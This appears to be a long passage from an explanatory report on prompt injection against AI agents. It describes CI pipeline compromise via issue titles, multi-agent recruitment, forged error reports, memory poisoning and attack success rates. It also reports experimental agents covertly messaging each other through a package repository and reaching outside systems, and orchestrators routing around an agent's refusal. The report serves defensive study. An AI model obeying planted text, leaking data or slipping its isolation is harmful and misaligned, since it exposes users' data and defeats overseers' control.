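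The attack also relied on a more ordinary mistake in permissions: containers that only needed to download packages could also write properties. A read-only credential would have closed this channel whatever the model did, but it might not have closed every channel through the repository. If a repository stores a package the first time somebody requests it, a second container may be able to tell from the response time whether anyone has requested that package before. This conveys one bit, and software can repeat the process to send many. Giving each account its own repository would be safer, though more expensive.

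ChatGPT also has an "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app does anything. eSecurity Planet recommends it, and it would probably have worked well against this demonstration, because the victim had asked about something unrelated and a request to open Gmail would have looked strange. A user who had just asked for a summary of the day's mail would have had much less reason to refuse.

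Agents can pass messages through a shared repository without any prompt injection. IlSoftware.it compares Check Point's finding with an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026, in which experimental agents in internal security tests wrote files to an Artifactory package service to leave messages for one another. They later got the service to make internet requests for them, and their activity eventually reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had planted text to make them do this, so isolation that depends on a model never looking for a way out is weak even when the agent hasn't been hijacked.

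### Public issues and the right to publish

Software projects increasingly use CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipelines to build, test and publish their programs automatically. GitHub's service for this, GitHub Actions, starts a workflow, a series of scripted steps on a temporary computer, whenever a chosen event happens. A workflow that publishes a new test version each night, for example, needs secrets, usually tokens that prove to a software marketplace that the upload comes from the project's team.

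A new issue can also start a workflow. Popular projects receive many issues, and somebody has to sort them, ask for missing details and close duplicates. This triage is a natural job for an agent.

An agent that triages GitHub issues can connect two very different levels of trust. Anybody with a GitHub account can file an issue on a public project, while only a few maintainers may publish a release. An older triage script might search an issue's title for the word "crash" and add a label, ignoring any command in the title. An agent interprets the title as language, so it may follow a command written there. If the agent can also run commands on the project's build machines, a stranger has some chance of running commands there by filing an issue.

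This risk comes from what a triage agent's commands can change, and the exposure set for reading captures little of it. On a public project, the agent mostly reads public text, so G contains little that isn't also in A, apart from the agent's own credentials.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran another coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, on every new issue. Willison (2026) explains that the workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt and allowed the agent to use Bash, which can run any command on the machine. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) shows how an outsider could use this workflow to compromise Cline's releases.

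The attacker files an issue whose title looks like an error message from a tool, followed by advice to install a certain package before continuing. If the agent installs the package, the package's installation script runs the attacker's code on the machine, and the attacker no longer needs to persuade the model.

The triage workflow didn't expose the publishing tokens directly, so the next step was cache poisoning. Workflows save files for reuse, such as downloaded libraries, in a cache. The attacker's program, running in the triage workflow, puts altered files into this cache. The nightly publishing workflow, which has access to the tokens, later loads and runs the altered files, so the attacker's code can copy the tokens.

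Khan found that an attacker could use this route to get the tokens for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and for two marketplaces that distribute extensions for code editors. The tokens belonged to the nightly test versions but could also publish production releases. He estimated that an attacker could have sent malware to millions of developers.

Somebody did use the flaw, though on a much smaller scale.

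| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts the AI triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw to Cline |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | Cline begins replacing its credentials but deletes the wrong token |
| 11 February | Cline notices the mistake and replaces credentials again |
| 17 February | An unknown person publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm |

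*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* gives the date of the report. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* describes the botched replacement and says that Cline didn't answer Khan's reports until he went public.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after Khan's disclosure, when the bad version appeared. The attacker almost certainly stole the token earlier, because Cline removed the vulnerable workflow half an hour after the disclosure. grith's account supports this. It says an unknown person found Khan's proof of concept in his test repository, used it against Cline and took the credentials before Cline replaced them. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* also reports that the attacker used the proof of concept before Khan meant to publish it. If Cline had answered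 in January, there might have been nothing to steal by the time anyone noticed the test repository.

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cites Cline's advisory that an unauthorised party gained access to an npm publishing token. The altered version of Cline stayed up for about eight hours, from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time. Its installation script quietly installed the AI agent OpenClaw on the computer of anyone who installed or updated Cline's command-line program in that period. grith estimates that OpenClaw was installed on about 4,000 machines.

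The harm seems to have been slight. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service (The Hacker News, 2026). But the intruder chose what to install, and none of Cline's safeguards kept the script from installing something that stole passwords instead. The known bad release was also confined to npm, although Khan had shown a route to the two marketplaces.

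Unlike demonstrations in which researchers attack copies and test accounts, this case involved an outsider using the flaw against real users. The evidence linking it to prompt injection is strong but not conclusive. Both grith and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attribute the token theft to Khan's technique, and the timing fits. But the advisory, as SafeDep relays it, establishes only that somebody had the token, and The Hacker News was cautious about who was behind the release.

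The attacker got in through prompt injection, but Snyk notes that the attack combined well-understood weaknesses. Several of them had ordinary remedies. A triage agent that can only add labels and post comments can't install a package. Separate credentials for test versions, without the right to publish production releases, would have made the stolen tokens much less useful. Plate recommends "trusted publishing", in which the registry checks that an upload comes from the project's approved workflow, and says projects should also switch off publishing through traditional tokens. Together, these measures would have made a copied token useless, but they would not by themselves stop an attacker whose code was already running inside the approved workflow.

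### How common the pattern is

Other projects have connected agents to their pipelines the way Cline did. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes the same combination in GitHub and GitLab pipelines, with agents that include Google's Gemini CLI, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. His employer, the security company Aikido, found it in at least five Fortune 500 companies and suspects that many others have it too. One affected repository was Gemini CLI's own, which Google patched within four days.

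CyberScoop quotes Daelman as calling the attack chain "practical, exploitable, and already present" in real pipelines. The claim is reasonable because five companies had workflows with the flaw, but that doesn't mean they lost data. Aikido published search rules so that others could find the pattern in their own workflows, and it also sells security software to the people who would use those rules.

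Finding the pattern doesn't show whether an attack would succeed. *GitInject* (2026) argues that earlier tests of prompt injection can't show this either, because they run agents in simulations that intercept every tool call and return a prepared answer. In a real pipeline, the outcome depends on details that these simulations omit. The agent's sandbox may hide the environment variables in which workflows often keep secrets. Network rules may block the outgoing request. The standard step that copies a project's files onto the build machine may leave a credential behind, and the token that GitHub gives each job may allow it to change the project or only read it.

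*GitInject* concludes that researchers have to test on real infrastructure, and the Cline case supports this. A simulation of the triage agent could have shown that it would install a stranger's package, but would not have shown that the triage and publishing workflows shared a cache, which made the installation so dangerous. Measuring a model's attack success rate could not have revealed that the tokens for test versions could also publish production releases.

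### Project settings that act before the user agrees

Untrusted repositories can expose credentials on programmers' own computers as well as in build systems. Programmers routinely copy unfamiliar projects onto their computers and open them, often with a coding agent that holds their keys. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found in *Caught in the Hook* that opening a malicious project in Claude Code could be enough to run the attacker's commands or leak the user's Anthropic API key.

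The attacks used configuration files. A project can include settings for Claude Code so that everyone working on it has the same set-up. Some settings define hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. Others list MCP servers, and starting a server on the user's computer runs a program. Settings can also change environment variables, which are named values that a program reads while it runs.

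Claude Code is supposed to ask whether the user trusts a project before the project's settings can do anything risky. According to HackerNoon (2026), a flaw in versions before 2.0.65 (CVE-2026-21852) let a malicious repository obtain data, including API keys, while the project was loading and before the user had confirmed that it was trustworthy. An environment variable can, for example, tell a program which server to contact. If the program applies such a setting and makes its first request, with the user's key attached, before asking about trust, the key has already been sent by the time the user can refuse.

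TechRadar rates the severity of this flaw at 5.3 out of 10. It rates CVE-2025-59536, which let a project run commands, at 8.7. A third flaw has no CVE number. Anthropic fixed all three before Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point published their report. OffSeq's database entry on the findings, *Caught in the Hook*, lists CVE-2025-59536 as not known to be exploited.

None of this requires prompt injection. When Claude Code runs a hook, ordinary software reads a line in a file and executes it without a language model interpreting it. The key would have leaked even if the model were completely immune to planted text. The confused deputy is the program around the model, so this case is much closer to Hardy's compiler than to Nora's support agent.

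Anthropic's developers could therefore fix the flaw by changing the program to ask the user first and apply the settings afterwards. No wording in the settings file can get around that order. Nobody has a comparable fix for the project's README file, which explains the project in ordinary language. An attacker can put instructions to the agent there too, and the agent will read them after the user agrees to trust the project, because reading such files is part of its job. The user has to decide whether to trust the project before the agent can help examine it.

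## How injections spread to other agents and later sessions

Splitting the furniture shop's agent in two may not protect its customer records. If one agent only read tickets and the other looked up records and sent email, Mallory's ticket would reach an agent that can do little harm by itself. But many platforms let agents hand work to each other, so the first agent may be able to get the second to do what the first can't. Many agents also have a memory that carries text from one session into the next, so planted text can take effect long after Nora has closed the ticket.

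### A ticket that recruits a second agent

ServiceNow makes software that organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. Its AI product, Now Assist, comes with ready-made agents that can find each other and pass tasks between them. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described how a user with few privileges could exploit this to read a restricted ticket.

The attack relied on three default settings that let one agent find another. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the orchestrator searches its team for one that can. The language model behind the agents has to support this discovery, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents also have to be on the same team. ServiceNow puts them on one team automatically when a customer deploys them to the same chat assistant, often without the customer realising it. Finally, each agent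 has to be marked as discoverable, which is the default when someone publishes it.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised incident tickets. The other could read, create and update many kinds of records, including tickets. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

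As this user, Costello filed a ticket whose description instructed any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the new one before doing its own task, and to look for another agent if it couldn't do this itself. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, that agent recruited the record-management agent, and the restricted text ended up in the new ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout.

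In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. AppOmni doesn't report how often any of these attacks worked.

### The administrator's privileges

By default, Now Assist agents act with the privileges of the user who starts the interaction, so both agents had the administrator's privileges and could reach nearly everything (G in the notation used for the shop's records). The attacker herself could reach only her own tickets (A).

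Recruiting the second agent didn't enlarge G, because the first agent already had an administrator's rights. It added actions. If Tᵢ is the set of actions that agent i can take, an attacker who hijacks any member of a team of n agents can try to use all of

T = T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ

The ticket-summarising agent had no tool for changing a ticket. The record-management agent did, and this gave the attacker her exfiltration channel.

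ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents had behaved as intended, and updated its documentation to make the risk clearer. Costello also told The Hacker News that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from the default settings. But the user still obtained text that the platform's access rules barred her from seeing. A customer who had set those rules correctly would have little reason to expect that a separate group of settings could let someone bypass them.

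Several of those settings could have stopped the attack. According to AppOmni, it works only when an agent's tools run without supervision. If the record-management agent's tools had been in supervised mode, the administrator would have had to approve the change, and an edit to a ticket would have looked odd to someone who had asked only for a summary. A separate setting, off by default, can override supervised mode for any agent with at least one autonomous tool. Putting the agents on different teams would have prevented the first agent from recruiting another. The first agent might still have followed the planted text, but only with its own tools.

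### Forging a report to the orchestrator

In the ServiceNow attack, the planted text contained an explicit request for another agent's help. An attacker can also get that help by making it look necessary.

An orchestrator chooses which agent should act next partly from the other agents' reports, such as that a page didn't load or a file needs a password. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that an attacker can forge these reports. In the paper's simplest example, a user asks what is in a file. The file contains a fake error message stating that the file must be run as a program to be viewed, followed by the attacker's code. The file-reading agent passes the message on accurately. The orchestrator treats the message as a real error and has a code-executing agent run the file.

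The attacker did not have to persuade the file-reading agent to do anything harmful. Triedman and colleagues see this as an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the orchestrator receives the attacker's request as a report from a trusted agent.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with two OpenAI models and two Google models from 2024. In the main test, the user asked the system to open a web page, and the page's content led it to try to download and run a program that would give an outsider control of the computer. The researchers ran each variant ten times and had the system record the attempt instead of running the program. Depending on the orchestrator, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, averaged across models. Older injection templates, used for comparison, succeeded in at most 1%.

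The researchers also had the user ask for such a program outright. The table compares the two for each model.

| Model | Success when the user asks directly, all frameworks | Success through the web page, AutoGen's three orchestrators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 58% to 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 88% to 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 73% to 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 33% to 60% |

GPT-4o never carried out the direct request, but systems built on it ran the attacker's program in most attempts. The paper's averages are less reliable than the ranges, because it reports an average of 58% for one AutoGen orchestrator even though no model scored below 60% with it.

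Stealing data was harder. On CrewAI, Triedman and colleagues planted instructions to compile a profile of the user from stored personal information and send it to the attacker. With GPT-4o in every role, the attack succeeded in 37% of attempts when the instructions were in a local file and 27% when they were on a web page. The researchers suggest that the theft failed more often because it took more steps.

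Some agents refused, but the system carried out the attack anyway. In one run, the coding agent declined to write the malicious program, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In other runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. An orchestrator is useful because it finds another way when an agent fails, but it can treat a refusal as a failure too unless its developers have made refusals final.

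Triedman and colleagues consider their attack different from indirect prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents. The planted text still arrives in content that an agent reads, so the attack fits Greshake and colleagues' description of indirect prompt injection. The text looks more like an error report than a command, so it is probably harder for a model trained to be suspicious of commands to recognise.

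### Do agents trust other agents more than people?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model that refuses a malicious command will obey the same command from another agent. They gave 18 models tools for running commands on a computer and tried to get them to install malware. The command came from the user, from hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or from a second agent that had read such a document.

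| Source of the command | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

These percentages are shares of models, so they are higher than shares of attempts would be. The researchers tried six versions of the prompt up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once. The most effective single version placed in a document worked on 77.8% of models, and the most effective one sent through another agent worked on all of them.

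The claim that models refuse people and obey other agents rests on very few models. Only one, a version of Llama 4, refused the user's command every time. That model, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all refused the command when it was in the document but ran it when it came from another agent.

Trust in fellow agents is one explanation, but the tests differed in other ways too. The user's prompt and the document surrounded the command with pushy text, such as a demand to act immediately without asking for confirmation, which may have aroused suspicion. The other agent sent the bare command, and the receiving agent's only job was to execute what the first agent sent. A model could therefore have complied because the message looked more ordinary, or because the developer had told it to, without trusting agents more than people. The cause matters to anyone trying to train the weakness away, but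 less to a company that has already built a system in which one agent reads documents and another does whatever it is told.

A handover between agents sometimes blocks an attack. In a further test, Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the general command tool with one that only checks whether a computer at a given network address responds, and tested it with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the attack came from the user or a document, all three models put the malicious command after the address in the tool's argument, and the command ran. When it came through another agent, each model kept only the address. But with a file-search tool that can launch programs, the attack worked on all three models, even through another agent.

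### Agents that belong to someone else

In all of these tests, one developer controlled every agent. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard, lets agents from different organisations work together. The shop's agent could use it to ask a courier's agent when Omar's sofa will arrive. The courier's agent might answer at once or ask questions first, and both agents can keep the exchange in memory until it ends.

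Unit 42 calls the abuse of such a conversation "agent session smuggling". Its researchers built a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for a summary of market news. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In a second test, the research assistant added its own requirements to the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. Both times the user got the news summary, and an ordinary chat window would have shown nothing else.

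A malicious MCP server can also steal data through the calls it receives, but it usually handles each call separately and runs no language model, whereas a remote agent can read each answer and adapt its next question. Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling outside its own tests and gives no success rate. It recommends that agents present signed credentials before they talk to each other. The credentials would prove that the courier's agent belongs to the courier, but Unit 42 concedes that they wouldn't stop an attacker who has taken over that agent.

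An attacker may not need to converse with an agent to inject instructions into it. Under A2A, each agent publishes an agent card describing its abilities and how to reach it, and other agents read these cards when choosing which agent to ask. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes how instructions in a card can lead the agent reading it to send user data to an attacker, which is the agent equivalent of tool poisoning.

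A company's customers can also send instructions to agents they were never meant to reach. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* tests this on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building teams of agents under a supervisor agent. The researchers posed as users of a sample energy-management application. They got the supervisor to describe the other agents in general terms, and then to pass a message word for word to the agent that handles solar panels. That agent opened a support ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker.

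Amazon's filter against prompt attacks was off in this application, and when Unit 42 turned it on, it stopped every attack. ServiceNow's protection had failed against Costello's ticket, but Unit 42 had developed its prompts against an unfiltered application, so this doesn't show that Amazon's filter is better than ServiceNow's.

### Injections that copy themselves

In 2024 two research groups built working examples of the self-copying text that Greshake and colleagues had compared to a computer worm. Triedman and colleagues summarise both. Cohen and colleagues' Morris II spread through a simulated company email system in which every mailbox had an AI assistant. It extracted confidential data from one mailbox after another, although its success depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old messages. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* spread among the agents of a single system.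 With GPT-4o, it got them to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

Whether such text dies out or spreads depends on the average number of new infections that each infected assistant causes:

R = k × r × s

Here k is the number of copies an assistant sends, r is the chance that another assistant reads a copy, and s is the chance that this second assistant obeys it and sends more copies. The infection grows if R is above 1. If each assistant writes to 50 contacts and half of their assistants read the message, the text spreads whenever s exceeds 4%. An attack success rate of 5%, which a company might find acceptable in tests, could therefore be enough for self-copying text to spread.

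One version of the ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT spread in a similar way. As Radware explains, the attacker's email got ChatGPT to collect addresses from the victim's inbox and leak them character by character. The attacker's server then sent the same email to each address. An ordinary program copied the email, so the model didn't have to reproduce it. This makes the attack more reliable, but it stops working if somebody takes down the server.

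All of these injections spread only in tests or demonstrations. In their March 2025 review of earlier work, Triedman and colleagues mention no outbreak among real users, and Radware reports only its own experiments. Neither group was looking for outbreaks, so this is weak evidence that none has happened.

### How planted text becomes a memory

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so an assistant with memory saves notes about the user, such as "Nora likes short answers", and the application adds them to the context window in later sessions. The model can save a note by calling a memory tool, or the application can have a model summarise each session when it ends.

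Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) describes an attack on the second method. The researchers used Amazon Bedrock Agents to build a travel assistant that could book trips and read web pages. At the end of each session, a model read the whole conversation and summarised the user's goals and the assistant's actions. Bedrock stored this summary, which developers could choose to keep for up to 365 days, and added it to the agent's standing instructions in later sessions.

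The attacker persuaded the user to give the assistant the address of a travel guide with hidden instructions. Bedrock uses tags to show the summarising model where the conversation begins and ends. These tags are ordinary text, so the attacker could write them too. The hidden text put the instructions between a fake closing tag and a fake opening tag, so they appeared to come from the developer instead of the web page.

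During the session, the assistant described the national parks in the guide and did nothing suspicious, because the planted text targeted the summary. In later sessions, the agent read the stored instructions and secretly sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. Amazon's filter was off, as in Unit 42's other Bedrock test. Amazon replied that turning it on easily reduces the risk.

Text loaded from memory no longer shows where it came from. It entered the first session as a tool result, which the model should treat as data, but it enters the next session among the standing instructions. Even Ye and colleagues' ideal model, which reliably knows the role of every piece of text, would not be protected, because the stored instructions now have the developer's role. Memory also undermines starting a new session for every ticket, since the new session can begin with text left by Mallory's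 ticket.

### Two rules in ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI had considered this danger before Radware found ZombieAgent. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail, it couldn't use its memory in the same chat, so instructions in an email couldn't make it save a memory. It also wouldn't open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory.

Radware found that the first rule stopped ChatGPT from going from Gmail to memory, but still let it read its memory first and then open Gmail. Files that the user shared could also change its memory, so the researchers planted instructions in a file. When the victim shared the file, ChatGPT stored two rules in its memory. One was to check for an email from the attacker with a certain subject line whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The other was to save any sensitive information that the user shared.

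The stored rules contained no web addresses for OpenAI's second protection to catch, because the addresses were in the email. From then on, ChatGPT leaked data before answering each message, even in a new chat. Radware also altered a medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

### CoSnitch: a memory that survives a password change

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how a web page could plant a memory in Microsoft's Copilot for personal accounts. The page contained hidden instructions to save a note. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Copilot saved the note and returned a normal-looking summary of the visible text. In one demonstration, the planted memory led Copilot to tell the user that a known security flaw posed no risk.

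The stored text remained until the user found the memory settings and deleted it. Companies usually respond to a compromised account by changing the password, ending all open sessions and setting the device up again. None of these steps deleted the stored text, so the assistant could still follow the attacker's instructions afterward.

Varonis found two further flaws in Copilot. The first let a link run an attacker's prompt as soon as the victim clicked it, and the second let that prompt send data from connected accounts to an outside server. The researchers discovered the first flaw by asking Copilot why such a link wouldn't work. Copilot's answer included an undocumented setting that made the link work.

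Varonis reported the flaws to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited the flaws.

Coding agents have had similar problems. jcmunera's *When the AI Forgets What It Knows* reports that Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco compromised Claude Code's memory, and that the compromise lasted across projects, sessions and restarts. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability in version 2.1.50.

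### False facts and delayed instructions

A planted memory can be a false fact about the user rather than an instruction. In April 2026, Johann Rehberger gave Claude Opus 4.7 a puzzle image he had made with ChatGPT and asked it to analyze the image. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* shows that Claude noticed something suspicious but still called its memory tool five times, once to check for existing memories and four times to add false ones, including that the user was called Neo and worked as an astronaut at NASA.

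These facts are harmless, but Mallory might plant a false email address for a customer or a false refund policy. Such a note contains no command for a filter to recognise, and an assistant that relies on it is using its memory as intended.

An attacker can also plant instructions that take effect later. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes a payload that enters an agent's memory through a single tool call, such as reading a crafted email, and stays inactive until the user brings up a sensitive topic. The agent behaves normally in most sessions and leaks data when the conversation contains something valuable to the attacker.

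In *Hidden in Memory*, another recent paper, the researchers measure separately whether an assistant stores a false memory, whether it retrieves that memory in a later session, and whether the memory then affects its behaviour. Promptfoo (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the six affected models. The chance that an attack succeeds in one later session is the product of the three:

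P = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | retrieved)

Suppose these are 60%, 50% and 20%. P is then only 6%. But the assistant needs to store the memory only once, and every later session gives it another 10% chance (50% × 20%) of taking effect. Over twenty sessions, the attack succeeds with a probability of

0.6 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 53%

if the sessions are independent. A test that checks only one later session would miss most of this risk.

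### Stealing what the assistant remembers

Attackers can also try to steal an agent's memory. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude targeted what Claude remembered about its user and spelled out personal details through a chain of links. He built a website that posed as a coffee shop. Paul called his account "The Memory Heist", and White Cloud Security's *The AI Is Now an Attack Surface* (2026) dates it to 9 July 2026.

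Willison (2026) points out that ordinary Claude chat already has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so the victim didn't need to connect an email account or share any files. Claude's memories of past conversations are the private data, and its page-opening tool can both bring in hostile instructions and send data out. Even a question about a coffee shop put confidential information at risk, because Claude brought its memories of the user into the session.

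dyb's *The Read-Only Lie* puts the emphasis on the channel instead, which Anthropic has since closed. But the channel would have been much less useful to Paul if Claude had known nothing about its user. Memory gives every new leak something to carry, even in a session where the user has revealed nothing.

At the shop, this weakens the safest arrangement described so far, in which the agent answers each ticket with the token of the customer who sent it. If M is the set of facts in the agent's memory, a hijack exposes

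E = (G ∪ M) \ A

When Mallory sends a ticket, her token still gives access only to her own record. But if the agent uses one memory for all customers and noted Omar's new address last week, that address is in M, and Mallory can ask for it. The shop can prevent this by giving each customer a separate memory, as Bedrock Agents typically do. Omar's memories would still be at risk whenever the agent reads a stranger's text, such as a product review by Mallory, while answering him.

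## How often attacks succeed, and what training and filters change

Nearly every attack described so far is a demonstration that planted text can work on a particular product. A shop deciding whether to give an agent its customer records also needs to know how often such attacks succeed. Published success rates for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, range from 0.5% to 63%. The tests use different attacks, allow the attacker different numbers of tries and define success differently.

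### A contest with 272,000 attempts

The 0.5% comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

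Each scenario begins with an agent partway through a job for a user. In 18 scenarios the agent uses tools for tasks such as shopping or banking, in 15 it works on code, and in 8 it operates a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The contestant controls one piece of text that the agent is about to read and must use it to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one scenario, a user asks for any urgent emails, and the contestant writes a marketing email that must get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

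The contestant also has to hide the attack, because users tend to see only an agent's final answer. In most scenarios, a program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model checks that the final answer doesn't give the attack away. (Seven scenarios use only the first check and two use only the second.)

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600. But contestants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The 37 exclude four scenarios from a trial round.) Successes against each model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

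More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Within the Claude family, though, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than raw capability.

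After the contest, 2,679 successful attacks were rerun on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded against 9 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so an attacker can make a reasonable first attempt without knowing much about a particular agent.

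### Are the contest's rates too high?

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because the contestants had more help than most attackers get. They knew the exact action to aim for, could read the agent's response before trying again, and could see the agent's whole conversation, whereas Mallory sees none of Nora's session. The organisers also asked developers to switch off separate filters, and they ran most models without written reasoning, which may have made the models more vulnerable. Against Kimi K2, 35% of the rerun attacks succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

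But the concealment rule lowers the reported success rates. Only 23.7% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions also passed the concealment check, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate. If the shop's agent emails Omar's address to Mallory and then tells Nora, the contest would count that as a failed attack, even though Mallory has the address.

The rates are also averages across all participants, including beginners, and each attack had to work within a single turn. A skilled attacker with time to adapt could exceed them. The results are therefore better described as an upper bound on typical attackers' success against these models than on a determined attacker's.

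Anthropic proposed the contest, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. But the contestants saw only random aliases for the models, so they could not deliberately go easy on a sponsor's model.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the Arena in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

### What repeated attempts add

Mallory can file as many tickets as she likes, so the success rate of a single attempt understates her chances. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

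P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time against a single attempt. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, 100 attempts would almost certainly include a success, but the reported failure rate for 100 attempts is much lower.

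| Attempts | Predicted if every attempt has a 4.7% chance | Reported | Predicted if 37% of scenarios never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% | 63.0% |

The formula goes wrong because scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the right figure for n scenarios is the average

P(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

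which is never higher than the simple formula's answer for the same average rate. Attackers soon succeed in the easy scenarios, and later attempts there add nothing to the total, while the hard scenarios hold out.

The last column of the table shows a simple version of this. It assumes that attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest, which keeps the average at 4.7%. The result closely matches the reported figures, but a very low success rate in the other 37% of scenarios would look almost the same after 100 attempts, so the match doesn't prove that those scenarios were safe.

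For a company, the average success rate across scenarios matters less than how easy its own agent is to attack. Mallory can expect to succeed within a few dozen tickets if the agent is an easy target, but may still fail after a hundred if it is a hard one.

An attacker who doesn't care which company she steals data from can estimate her successes by multiplying the single-attempt rate by the number of targets. If a text works on 0.2% of agents and she sends it once to each of 10,000 companies, she can expect about 20 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

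### Developers' figures

Developers now publish their own attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table collects figures that journalists and the security writer Bruce Schneier have taken from these cards. "Mixed" means a benchmark covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
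| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | Not stated | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mixed | 15 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed | 15 | 2.0% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mixed | 15 | 20.0% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 1 | 3.77% | |

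The same model can be very safe in one setting and easy to hijack in another. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Tool use was the most vulnerable of the Arena's three settings, with 4.82% of attempts succeeding, compared with 2.51% for coding. A support agent like the shop's mainly uses tools, so a developer's figures for coding would be a poor guide to its safety.

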